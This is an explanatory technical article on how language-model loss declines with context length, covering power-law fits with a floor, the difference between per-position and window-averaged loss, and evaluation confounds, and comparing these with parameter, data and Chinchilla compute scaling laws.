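# How language-model loss falls with context length, compared with parameter and data scaling

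## What is measured when loss is plotted against context length?

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text that might follow a given passage. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, adjusting its parameters, the numerical weights inside it, so that it gives high probability to the text that actually comes next. The average error that remains is the model's loss. Adding parameters or training text lowers the loss, and the curves fitted to these declines are called scaling laws. A trained model's loss also falls as it receives more of the text before the word it has to predict. Comparing this decline with the other two takes some care, because researchers plot several different quantities under the label "loss against context length", and these can differ by a factor of two in the part relevant to the comparison.

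### Tokens and cross-entropy

A tokenizer, which developers fix before training, splits text into tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their tokenizer turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

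A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually occurred, and the cross-entropy loss is the average over all the tokens scored. Suppose a text begins "The ferry left" and continues "at noon today", and the model gives "at" a probability of 0.5, "noon" 0.02 and "today" 0.1. With natural logarithms, the three losses are 0.69, 3.91 and 2.30, and their mean is 2.30 nats per token (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms produce). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, while one that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

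Papers also report the same result in other units. Dividing by ln 2, which is 0.693, converts 2.30 nats per token to 3.32 bits per token. Raising e to the power of the loss in nats gives the perplexity, here 10, which corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. *Extending Input Contexts of Language Models through Training on Segmented Sequences* (2023) uses this standard definition. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) leaves the exponential out of its formula for "perplexity", which therefore gives an ordinary loss, so it is worth checking the definition before comparing numbers.

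Converting bits per token to bits per character requires the average length of a token. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tabulated it for four models and nine collections of text. With the tokenizer of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a token covers an average of 4.79 characters of C4, a large collection of web pages, but only 3.93 characters of poetry from Project Gutenberg. Our 3.32 bits per token would be 0.69 bits per character on C4 and 0.85 on the poetry. The same conversion applies to the horizontal axis, where 4,096 tokens are about 19,600 characters of C4 and 16,100 of the poetry.

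### How earlier tokens reach the prediction

Most of these models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. Each token has a vector of numbers, which an attention layer uses to compute three others, called the query, key and value. The layer compares the query at the current position with the keys at all earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's vector. The model repeats this over many layers, then computes next-token probabilities from the resulting vector. Scheibner and colleagues point out that without explicit information about position, this calculation treats near and far tokens alike, as long as both fit in the window. Practical models add positional information, and how well they use distant tokens depends partly on how they add it.

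A mask stops each position from reading the tokens after it, so one pass over 1,024 tokens yields predictions with different amounts of context, from almost none at the start of the sequence to about a thousand tokens at the end. The context length, c, of a prediction is the number of preceding tokens available for it. The training window is the length of the sequences developers train the model on, which caps c during training.

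### A power law with a floor

Two groups that fitted loss against context length, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, and Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, chose the same form:

L(c) = F + a·c^(−b)

F is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches as context grows without limit. The coefficient a sets the size of the excess over the floor, and the context exponent b sets how fast that excess shrinks. In an invented example with F = 2, a = 2 and b = 0.5, the loss is 4 nats with one token of context, 3 with four, 2.5 with sixteen and 2.25 with sixty-four. Each doubling of context multiplies the excess by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71.

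On ordinary axes, loss falls steeply with context length and then flattens, dropping by 1.75 nats between 1 and 64 tokens but by only 0.19 between 64 and 1,024. If both axes are logarithmic, a power law with no floor is a straight line of slope −b, while one with a floor slopes down at first and then bends toward the horizontal. Subtracting the floor F before plotting straightens the curve, but F can't be observed directly and has to be extrapolated. If the estimate is too high, the subtracted curve bends downward at the right-hand end, and if it is too low, the curve still flattens. Over a short range of c, a higher floor with a larger exponent can fit about as well as a lower floor with a smaller one.

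### The text's share of the loss and the model's

Some of the loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. Several times of day could follow "The ferry left at", for example, so no model can always predict the right one. The lowest average loss any predictor could reach given the previous c tokens is the conditional entropy, H(c), which is a property of the text alone. If the statistics of the text are the same everywhere, H(c) cannot rise with c, since a predictor can ignore the extra context. Its limit is the entropy rate, the unpredictability that remains with unlimited context. In a set of conference slides, Dębowski (2016) informally describes the entropy rate as the average number of yes/no questions that someone who knows the language needs to guess the next letter, given all the letters before it.

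A model's loss is H(c) plus a term for its own error. Let P be the true probabilities of the next token given the last c tokens, and Q the model's. Then

average of −log Q = average of −log P + average of log(P/Q)

where the averages run over real text. The first term on the right is H(c). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when Q equals P. Suppose that after a certain phrase one word follows 80% of the time and another 20%, and the model says 60% and 40%. The unavoidable loss is 0.500 nats, the model's loss is 0.592, and the missing 0.092 is the divergence. Shi and colleagues derive the split for a model with limited context, and one step of the derivation matters here. A model that receives only c tokens makes the same prediction whatever came before them, so the older text averages out, and the fair standard of comparison is the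 best predictor with those c tokens. The best predictor with the whole document would be the wrong yardstick.

With natural text nobody knows P, so a measurement gives only the sum, which is an upper bound on H(c). Artificial data can separate the two terms. Shi and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of 60 bits, where the answer to each task is the exclusive-or of two particular bits (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). If either bit lies outside the visible context, the best possible prediction is a 50/50 guess, which has a loss of ln 2. The minimum loss is therefore ln 2 times the share of tasks with a bit outside the context, and it falls as the context grows. Nearly all of the model's measured loss was this minimum, which is set by the data. With 17 bits visible, the model's loss was 0.4648 and the minimum was 0.4643; with 50 visible, the figures were 0.0613 and 0.0612.

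There is no reason to expect the same of language models in general. Kaplan and colleagues found that modestly sized models trained on windows of only 8 tokens could beat their largest models trained on 1,024-token windows at predicting the earliest tokens, because the small-window models could devote all their capacity to those tokens. The long-window models must therefore have had avoidable error at short context, so their loss there exceeded H(c). *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), a theoretical paper on random grammars, uses measured loss as a proxy for conditional entropy at long context. That is safe only if the error there is small or nearly constant in c. Even a perfectly extrapolated floor F is the entropy rate plus whatever error the model retains at unlimited context.

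### Three curves under one label

*Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) builds a triangular table for each text, which makes the possible measurements easy to tell apart. Each cell has two coordinates, the token the model predicts and the place where the visible text begins. The fifth token has four cells, since the visible text can start at the first, second, third or fourth token.

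Loss by position measures how well a model predicts each token from all the tokens before it in the document, such as token 2 from token 1 and token 3 from the first two. The losses at each position are averaged over many documents. A single pass through a document gives the loss at every position. But the tokens being predicted at positions 10 and 1,000 are different words in different parts of the document, so a difference in loss between them may not be due to context length alone.

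Loss by visible context is measured by predicting the same target tokens from different amounts of preceding text, such as the previous 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens. This comes closest to isolating the effect of more context, but it requires many more passes. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* uses a version that predicts each token from the previous K tokens, or from all the preceding text if there are fewer than K. When documents are short and K is large, most tokens can have fewer than K tokens before them.

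The third quantity is the average loss over all positions in a window of length T, measured as T varies. Kaplan and colleagues use such an average, over 1,024 tokens, as their principal metric, but they also report loss at individual positions. *L²M* (2025), which studies how the statistical dependence between stretches of text grows with their length, reports window averages and position-by-position losses separately. Xiong and colleagues fit "validation loss" as a function of context length c without specifying whether it is the loss at position c or the average up to c, though they plot the loss at each position elsewhere in the paper.

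The ambiguity has a calculable size. Suppose loss by position is F + a·c^(−b) with b below 1. The sum of c^(−b) from c = 1 to T is close to the area under that curve, T^(1−b)/(1−b). Dividing by T gives the window average:

average loss over the window ≈ F + a·T^(−b)/(1−b)

Averaging leaves the floor and the exponent unchanged but multiplies the excess by 1/(1−b), which is 1.33 for b = 0.25, 2 for b = 0.5 and 4 for b = 0.75. The invented curve above, with b = 0.5, illustrates the factor of 2.

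| Tokens | Loss at that position | Average over a window of that length | Ratio of the two excesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.000 | 3.392 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 2.500 | 2.833 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 2.250 | 2.456 | 1.83 |
| 256 | 2.125 | 2.239 | 1.91 |
| 1,024 | 2.063 | 2.122 | 1.95 |

At 1,024 tokens, the average loss over the window and the loss at the last position differ by 3%, which would be hard to see on a plot that includes the floor. With the floor subtracted, the average is nearly double the loss at the last position. A window must be about four times as long for its average to match the loss at a given position, so confusing the two curves leads to a fourfold error in how much context a given loss requires. The exponent is safer to compare across papers than the level, though at short windows the averaged curve has not yet reached its final slope. When b is above 1, the averaged curve no longer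 has the same exponent as the underlying one, because the first few tokens dominate the sum and the averaged excess shrinks roughly as 1/T however steep the underlying curve is.

### What else changes along the curve

Averaging can make longer context appear to help when it doesn't. A model that follows the invented curve up to 64 tokens but makes no use of anything older would have a constant per-token loss of 2.25 from there on. Its window average would still fall, from 2.456 at 64 tokens to 2.302 at 256 and 2.263 at 1,024, because the badly predicted opening tokens make up a smaller share of a longer window.

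The same thing happens whenever an evaluation cuts a document into blocks. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a 2,048-token window. The document becomes two full blocks and a remainder, and the first prediction in the remainder is based on a single token, although 4,096 others precede it in the document. Researchers call this the early token curse. It favors models with longer windows, because they split the document into fewer blocks and so make fewer predictions with little context. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced ALiBi, a way of encoding position that allows a model to run on inputs longer than its training window, and perplexity improved on longer inputs. According to the paper's own analysis, this improvement came largely from reducing the early token curse rather than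 from the model using distant text.

The usual remedy is a sliding window, in which the blocks overlap and only the last S tokens of each are scored. According to *Shortformer* (2020), with a window of L tokens, each prediction has between 1 and L tokens of context if the blocks are separate, and between L − S + 1 and L with a sliding window. Setting S to 1 gives every prediction the full window, except at the start of the document, but requires a forward pass for each token.

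Packing is a related problem. To avoid wasting computation on padding, developers often join documents end to end and cut the stream into windows of equal length. A token at position 900 may then be the second word of a new article, with 898 tokens about something else before it. The text that Kaplan and colleagues collected averages about 1,130 tokens per document, so 1,024-token windows cut from a continuous stream of it would average 0.9 document boundaries each. Unrelated text helps little with prediction, so a curve measured on packed windows will tend to understate how much a thousand tokens of relevant context can lower the loss. Some systems block attention across document boundaries, which excludes the unrelated text, but a token's position in the window then no longer equals the amount of context visible to the model.

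Using only unbroken documents introduces a selection effect, because few documents are long. Scheibner and colleagues dropped every C4 string shorter than 4,096 tokens from their main measurement. This keeps the sample the same at every point of the curve, which is the right choice for measuring its shape, but the curve then describes long web pages, which may differ from ordinary ones in genre and repetitiveness. The alternative is to average each position over all the documents that reach it. The mix of documents then changes with position, so loss may fall only because long documents are easier to predict.

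The hardest confound to remove is that documents themselves may change as they go on. Genzel and Charniak (2002), in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, proposed that sentences taken out of context become harder to predict as an article proceeds. They reasoned that the most efficient way to send information through a noisy channel is at a constant rate, so if writers are efficient, each word should carry the same information on average given everything before it. Genzel and Charniak could not test this directly, since no model of the time made good use of long context. But the information in a word given everything before it equals its information given only the earlier words in its sentence, minus what the previous sentences reveal about it. Previous sentences should reveal more as they accumulate, so the first quantity can stay constant only if the second rises.

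On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper articles, the entropy estimates rose with sentence number under both a model that conditions on the three preceding words and a statistical parser. A third estimator, applied to a year of the *Wall Street Journal*, showed the same rise apart from an anomaly at the second sentence. Genzel and Charniak attributed the anomaly to stock phrases, as 1.5% of second sentences began with "the terms were not disclosed". Prepositions and determiners also became harder to predict, so the rise did not come only from rarer nouns appearing later.

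If constancy held exactly, an ideal predictor's loss would be the same at every position, even though context helped it more and more. The two methods would then lead to opposite conclusions about whether context matters.

Neural models made it possible to test constancy directly, and Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023) did so in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*. (By "entropy rate" they mean the trend over a document, not the limit defined above.) They noted that the 2002 result was necessary for constancy but not sufficient, because out-of-context difficulty can rise whether the full quantity rises, falls or stays constant. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a transformer with a 1,024-token window, on *New York Times* articles, on web news written after the model's training, and on an Arabic newspaper. They then averaged the loss at each word position over thousands of test articles.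 A simple three-word model reproduced the 2002 rise on all three collections. Under GPT-2, loss fell sharply at the start of documents in all three. It then kept declining toward a plateau on the *Times*, rose again before levelling off on the web news, and rose slowly before turning down on the Arabic newspaper.

Small choices in method changed these curves. Giving the model an article's title lowered the loss on the opening words but made almost no difference after the first hundred. This alone accounted for the early rise in web news. On the Arabic articles, a statistical test for trend found an increase with the fine-tuned model and a decrease with the original. Verma and colleagues concluded that there was no clear support for constancy. Their result is less informative about long context than it may appear, because most of their articles were short and they plotted only the first 500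 tokens. The evidence does seem solid that out-of-context difficulty rises in news text and that full-context loss still falls over the opening stretch. To that extent, loss by position probably understates how much context helps in news. *L²M* finds that loss declines with position in books and gives falling conditional entropy as the likely explanation.

Once a text runs past the end of a model's window, the visible context stops growing, so any further change in loss should come from drift in the text. Verma and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia articles of up to 5,000 words, sliding GPT-2's window forward 64 tokens at a time. They expected the loss to rise, but it fluctuated, and too few articles were long enough to distinguish a trend from noise.

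## What shape does the curve have?

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues plotted the loss at every position T of a 1,024-token window for six transformers with about a million to several hundred million parameters. Each curve followed a power law plus a constant floor. The smallest model's loss was 4.0 + 3.2·T^(−0.47) and the largest model's was 2.3 + 5.4·T^(−0.62). The four models in between had floors from 3.4 down to 2.4 and exponents from −0.56 to −0.61.

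The largest model's curve starts at 7.7 nats and drops to 3.60 by the tenth position, 2.61 by the hundredth and 2.37 by the last. About 77% of the total fall comes in the first ten tokens and 96% in the first hundred. At the last position, the loss is only 0.07 nats above the published floor of 2.3. That gap is smaller than the 0.1-nat range of values that round to 2.3 (2.25 to 2.35). The fits therefore describe the first thousand tokens well but are little help in predicting how much the next thousand would lower the loss.

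The same shape appears in video but not in images. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that video loss, measured frame by frame, follows a power law plus a constant. For images, which the models predicted pixel by pixel, the loss was highest for the first pixels and near the center of the picture. So the loss of a transformer trained to predict a sequence does not always follow a power law in position.

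### Fits up to 32,768 tokens

Xiong and colleagues extended the measurement with Llama 2 Long, a set of four models that they made by training Meta's Llama 2 models on another 400 billion tokens in longer sequences. They fitted the loss with

L(c) = (α/c)^β + γ

This is the same curve in different notation. The floor F is γ, the exponent b is β, and the coefficient a is α^β. For the model with 7 billion parameters (7B), α is 25.4 and β is 0.45, so a is 25.4^0.45, or 4.29. The constant α is the context length at which the loss is exactly 1 nat above the floor. The table gives both sets of fits in the same notation, with the last two columns calculated from the published constants.

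| Model | Training window | Floor F | Coefficient a | Exponent b | Context at which the excess is 1 nat | Excess at the end of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, smallest | 1,024 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.47 | 12 | 0.12 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, largest | 1,024 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 0.62 | 15 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 Long 7B | 32,768 | 1.56 | 4.29 | 0.45 | 25.4 | 0.040 |
| Llama 2 Long 13B | 32,768 | 1.45 | 4.16 | 0.48 | 19.5 | 0.028 |
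| Llama 2 Long 34B | 16,384 | 1.41 | 4.21 | 0.50 | 17.7 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 Long 70B | 16,384 | 1.35 | 4.35 | 0.51 | 17.9 | 0.031 |

The floors of the two groups are not directly comparable because the models were tested on different text and use different tokenizers. The Llama tokenizer has a vocabulary of only about 32,000 tokens. Xiong and colleagues note that it often produces about 10% more tokens than GPT-3.5's for the same text, so each token carries less information and is easier to predict on average.

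The 7B curve shows how unevenly the gains are spread.

| Context (tokens) | Loss (nats) | Fall since the previous row | Share of the total fall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.85 | – | – |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.77 | 65% |
| 100 | 2.10 | 0.98 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 1.63 | 0.12 | 99% |
| 32,768 | 1.60 | 0.03 | 100% |

The first hundred tokens of context account for nearly nine tenths of the total gain, and those from 1,000 to 32,768 account for less than 4%. If the power law continued forever, all the context beyond 32,768 tokens would lower the loss by another 0.04 nats.

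Each doubling of the 70B model's context multiplies only the part of the loss above the floor, γ, by 2^(−β), or about 0.7. Xiong and colleagues write that doubling the context should reduce the loss by this factor "plus a model specific constant" of (1 − 2^(−β))·γ. The algebra is correct, but readers who drop the constant wrongly conclude that each doubling cuts the whole loss by 30%. At 8,192 tokens the fitted loss is 1.394 nats, of which 1.35 is floor and 0.044 is excess. At 16,384 tokens the excess is 0.031 and the loss is 1.381, a reduction of about 1%. Multiplying the whole loss by 0.7 would give 0.98 nats, far below the floor.

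### A position or an average?

It is unclear whether Xiong and colleagues fitted the loss at position c or the running average. At 32,768 tokens, their 7B fit gives 1.60 nats. If that is the loss at the last position, the average over the whole window would be about 1.63. Their best perplexities for 7B models on 32,768-token samples correspond to 1.84 nats on books, 1.91 on web pages and 1.33 on Wikipedia. The spread between kinds of text is about twenty times the 0.03-nat difference between the two quantities, so it is impossible to tell which one they fitted without knowing the mix of text they used.

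Whether the fit describes the loss at each position or a running average matters more for the excess than for the total. At 1,000 tokens the 7B fit has an excess of 0.19 nats, but if the fit describes a running average, the excess at that position is only about 0.11. The gains would then be even more concentrated at the start, with about 94% of the fall in the first hundred tokens instead of 88%. The two kinds of loss can be hard to tell apart on a plot. *L²M* measures models on books over a 4,096-token window and notes that the average lies very close to the losses at late positions, which take up little room on a logarithmic axis but make up most of the window.

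A side experiment by Xiong and colleagues gives a rough check on the size of the long tail. Llama 2 encodes position by rotating the query and key vectors, and its original settings sharply reduce attention to distant tokens. With those settings, their models could not reliably reproduce the first sentence of an input longer than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after extensive training on long sequences. Slowing the rotation let the models do this for inputs up to the full 32,768 tokens. It also lowered the average loss on samples of that length by 0.035 nats on books, 0.008 on Wikipedia and 0.005 on web pages.

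If a model followed the 7B curve for 5,000 tokens and then gained nothing from older text, its average loss over 32,768 tokens would be about 0.03 nats higher than the full curve's, or 0.02 if the fit describes averages. The old settings probably didn't cut off context this sharply, but in both the fit and the experiment, context beyond the first few thousand tokens lowers loss by hundredths of a nat.

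### Does the shape hold for the same target tokens?

*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) measured the loss of GPT-J and two versions of GPT-2 at context lengths of up to 1,023 tokens. The test set was small, with eight documents totaling 20,672 tokens from fiction, an online manual and European Parliament proceedings.

GPT-J's loss seemed to level off between 16 and 64 tokens of context for most parts of speech, but its loss on proper nouns fell steadily throughout. The early flattening agrees with the Llama fit, in which 85% of the fall happens by 64 tokens, so changes in the text along a document cannot be the main reason for the steep start.

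Loss can keep falling after the curve looks flat. Claude Shannon, who estimated the entropy of English in the mid-twentieth century by having people guess the next letter, thought it approached a plateau at around 100 characters of context. Using language models, Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on many kinds of text was still falling at about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens of web text.

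### Power law or logarithm?

A logarithm, the obvious alternative to a power law, fits the 7B curve poorly. Under a logarithm, each tenfold increase in context would lower the loss by the same amount, but successive tenfold increases in the 7B curve lower it by 2.77, 0.98, 0.35 and 0.12 nats. A logarithmic curve with the same endpoints, at 1 and 32,768 tokens, would give a loss of 3.72 nats at 181 tokens, where the fit gives 1.97. These values come from the fitted curve, not raw measurements, but the fit would have to miss its data by well over a nat for the data to be logarithmic. A logarithm also has no lower limit. One that matched the 7B curve at 1 and 100 tokens would reach zero loss, meaning perfect prediction, at about 1,300 tokens.

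Between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, a logarithm that matches the 7B curve at both ends stays within about 0.01 nats of it, so the two are hard to tell apart over a short range. A plot covering only those lengths could therefore make loss appear to fall by the same amount with each doubling of context length, and extending that line would greatly overstate the gain at a million tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues found power laws "qualitatively much more accurate" than logarithms for parameters, data and compute, but they didn't make this comparison for position in the context. The case against a logarithm in context length rests on the calculation above. That calculation doesn't show that a power law is exactly right, because other curves also fall quickly and then flatten. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that conditional entropy declines toward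 a limit as a power law, rather than deriving it.

### How the floor and the exponent trade off

Even if the form is right, its constants are less certain than two decimal places suggest. Compare the 7B fit with an invented alternative:

- 1.56 + 4.29·c^(−0.45)
- 1.50 + 2.95·c^(−0.35)

From 100 to 10,000 tokens, these curves differ by at most 0.014 nats, which is less than 1% of the loss. With slightly noisy measurements from only that range, it would be hard to tell an exponent of 0.45 from one of 0.35. Outside that range they differ more. At one token of context, the loss is 5.85 nats on the first curve and 4.45 on the second. Beyond 32,768 tokens, the loss can fall by another 0.040 nats on the first curve and 0.078 on the second.

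One advantage of starting at c = 1, as Xiong and colleagues did, is that measurements at very short context would rule out the second curve. But this helps only if one power law fits the whole range. The nearest few tokens mostly help with grammar and common phrases, while text thousands of tokens back is more likely to help with names and subject matter, and there is no obvious reason for the two gains to shrink at the same rate.

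Suppose that the true curve were a sum of a fast and a slow decline:

L(c) = 1.3 + 4·c^(−0.6) + 0.6·c^(−0.15)

Drawing a single power law with a floor through three points of this curve gives different constants depending on the range.

| Points used (tokens) | Fitted floor | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 32 and 1,024 | 1.47 | 0.54 |
| 1, 181 and 32,768 | 1.41 | 0.49 |
| 32, 1,024 and 32,768 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

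All three rows describe the same invented text and model. The fit to the first 1,024 tokens stays within 0.05 nats of the true curve over that range, which would look excellent on a plot running from 1 to 6 nats. But its floor is 0.17 nats too high, and it misses the slow decline that dominates at long context. The estimated floor and exponent both drop as the fitting range moves to longer contexts.

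This is a reason not to conclude much from the gap between the exponent of 0.62 for Kaplan and colleagues' largest model and the 0.45 to 0.51 for Llama 2 Long. The newer models may gain from context at a slower proportional rate, but measuring over a longer range could by itself produce a gap in the same direction. The tokenizers and texts also differ. A fair comparison would fit both models' losses over the same range of c, on the same documents, and report how much the floor can change before the fit becomes noticeably worse.

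Leaving out the floor has a much larger effect. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total 7B loss is 0.28 between 1 and 10 tokens, 0.17 between 10 and 100, 0.08 between 100 and 1,000, and 0.03 between 1,000 and 10,000. A fit without a floor could return almost any exponent in that range, depending on where the measurements began and ended. Kaplan and colleagues' best-known exponents for parameters and data come from fits without a floor, so they can't be compared directly with the context exponents in the table.

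### From 32,768 tokens to 10 million

If the fits can't determine the floor, the next step is to measure loss at longer contexts. *COBS* (2026) reports loss by position at 32,000 tokens on long natural documents for several kinds of sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected blocks of the earlier text. The COBS method had the lowest average loss, at 1.633 nats, compared with 1.727 for ordinary attention. The paper treats that average as weak evidence, because good predictions at short context can hide poor ones at long context. It puts more weight on the far end of the curve, where loss stayed flat under COBS but rose under weaker selection methods.

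A curve that looks flat at that distance could still follow a power law. The 7B fit declines by only 0.015 nats between 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, which would be almost invisible on a plot of the total loss. Detecting a continued decline requires a very large sample or a type of text in which distant context improves prediction more than usual.

AI companies have tended to use code for their longest curves. NVIDIA (2025) measured the base version of Nemotron 3 Nano on code repositories of more than a million tokens each, and the loss was still falling at a million. NVIDIA had trained the model on sequences of 512,000 tokens, so the second half of the curve covers contexts longer than any in training. In Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the curve for Llama 4 Scout covers 10 million tokens of code, about 39 times the 256,000-token training window. Google had also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 10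 million tokens by early 2024, which a researcher on the project said was close to the thermal limit of the company's chips (Gartenberg, 2024, *What is a long context window?*).

Code probably benefits more from long context than most text does, because a function defined in one file may be called hundreds of thousands of tokens later, and a repository repeats its own names and conventions throughout. Neither NVIDIA nor Meta gives a fitted floor or exponent with its curve, so these two releases don't show whether the decline follows the power law seen at shorter lengths. They also provide little evidence about how loss would change over a million tokens of prose.

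Both companies plotted a cumulative average, which can keep falling after a model has stopped gaining from context. According to *MesaNet* (2025), which proposes an alternative to standard attention, the average can fall even while the loss at individual positions is rising.

The effect is large enough to matter here. Suppose a model's loss by position follows a power law with an exponent of 0.45, then stops improving at 512,000 tokens. Between 512,000 and a million tokens, its cumulative average would still fall by 84% as much as if the power law had continued. This ratio is b/(2·(1 − 2^(−b))), where b is the exponent, so it doesn't depend on the floor or the coefficient. If the model instead stopped improving at 256,000 tokens, its average between there and 10 million tokens would still fall a little over half as much as under a continuing power law.

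NVIDIA's curve rules out a serious breakdown past the training length. The average loss at a million tokens is below the average at 512,000, so the mean loss must have been lower in the second half of the sequence than in the first. But the curve does not show that the model benefited from the additional context in that second half. A plot of loss by position over the same repositories would be more informative, and comparing loss on the same target tokens with 512,000 and then a million tokens visible would be better still.

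Some models do break down past their training length. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) measured perplexity by position for Mamba models, which carry earlier text forward in a fixed-size state instead of attending to it token by token. For Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, perplexity rose beyond the training length at every model size, in several cases by orders of magnitude. The paper notes that it should ideally not rise at all, since a longer context can only add information about the next token. A hundredfold rise in perplexity adds 4.6 nats to the loss, more than the 4.25 nats by which the entire context lowers the Llama 7B model's loss. Nemotron 3 also consists largely of Mamba-2 layers, but it has a few attention layers as well and was trained on far longer sequences.

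## How does loss fall with parameters, data and compute?

A single trained model is enough to plot loss against context length, but the curves for parameters (N), training tokens (D) and compute (C) require many training runs. To isolate the effect of one quantity, researchers vary it while keeping the others large enough not to limit performance, then fit a curve to the resulting losses.

### Three power laws without a floor

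Kaplan and colleagues varied N from 768 to 1.5 billion, not counting the embeddings (the stored vectors for each token in the vocabulary and each position in the window). They trained these models almost to convergence on all of their web text. For the data law, they trained one large model on subsets of the text and ended each run when the loss on held-out text stopped falling. For compute, they found the model size with the lowest loss at each budget, then adjusted the budgets to estimate the least compute that could have reached the same loss. They approximated C as 6ND because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training works backward through the network to adjust the weights.

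The losses lay close to straight lines on logarithmic axes, so the fits are power laws with no constant term for a minimum loss. The parameter law, for example, is L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c = 8.8 × 10^13. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

| Quantity | Range | Exponent | Doubling it multiplies the loss by | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
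| Parameters | 768 to 1.5 billion | 0.076 | 0.95 | 9,100-fold |
| Training tokens | 22 million to 23 billion | 0.095 | 0.94 | 1,500-fold |
| Compute | eight orders of magnitude | 0.050 | 0.97 | 1,000,000-fold |

Under this law, a model with one billion parameters and ample data would have a loss of 2.38 nats, and one with two billion would have a loss of 2.25. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the lines had to flatten before the loss reached zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

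They also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the loss with

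L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The floor E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data.

The best split of a fixed budget follows from balancing those two terms. If C is 6ND, making the model 1% larger means training on about 1% less text. This lowers the parameter term by α percent and raises the data term by β percent. At the optimum, the two changes cancel:

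α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) gives a best model size proportional to C^a, with a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5 and the best number of training tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different durations each and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave a = 0.50.
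- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of various sizes on each, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best size. This gave a = 0.49. (*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in such parabola fits.)
- They fitted the formula above to all the final losses, which gave a = 0.46.

All three results imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Training used the same compute as their company's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text, although they warn that its larger training set may have contained more of the test text.

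The third estimate contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from a published figure by reading each point's position and color. They left out five outliers and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
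| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the values it was minimizing so small that it stopped too early. This also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported such a narrow range for a, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β to 0.28 in the paper made the published formula even less accurate.

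The error was easy to miss because the two fits predict similar losses. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, both give 2.53 nats, though limited data accounts for 0.48 nats of this in the original and 0.36 in the refit, which has a higher floor. At Chinchilla's size, the original predicts 1.92 nats and the refit 1.97. In the original fit, the balance equation at that size has 0.029 on the parameter side and 0.041 on the data side, so more text would have been a better use of the compute. In the refit, both sides are about 0.028. The original constants imply an optimum of around 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit agrees with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

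### Why the two groups disagreed

Developers would allocate their compute very differently with an exponent of 0.73 than with one of 0.50, and for two years the only published explanation of why the two estimates differed was a conjecture. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, on one schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this made shorter runs look worse than they should, and so made extra data look less useful.

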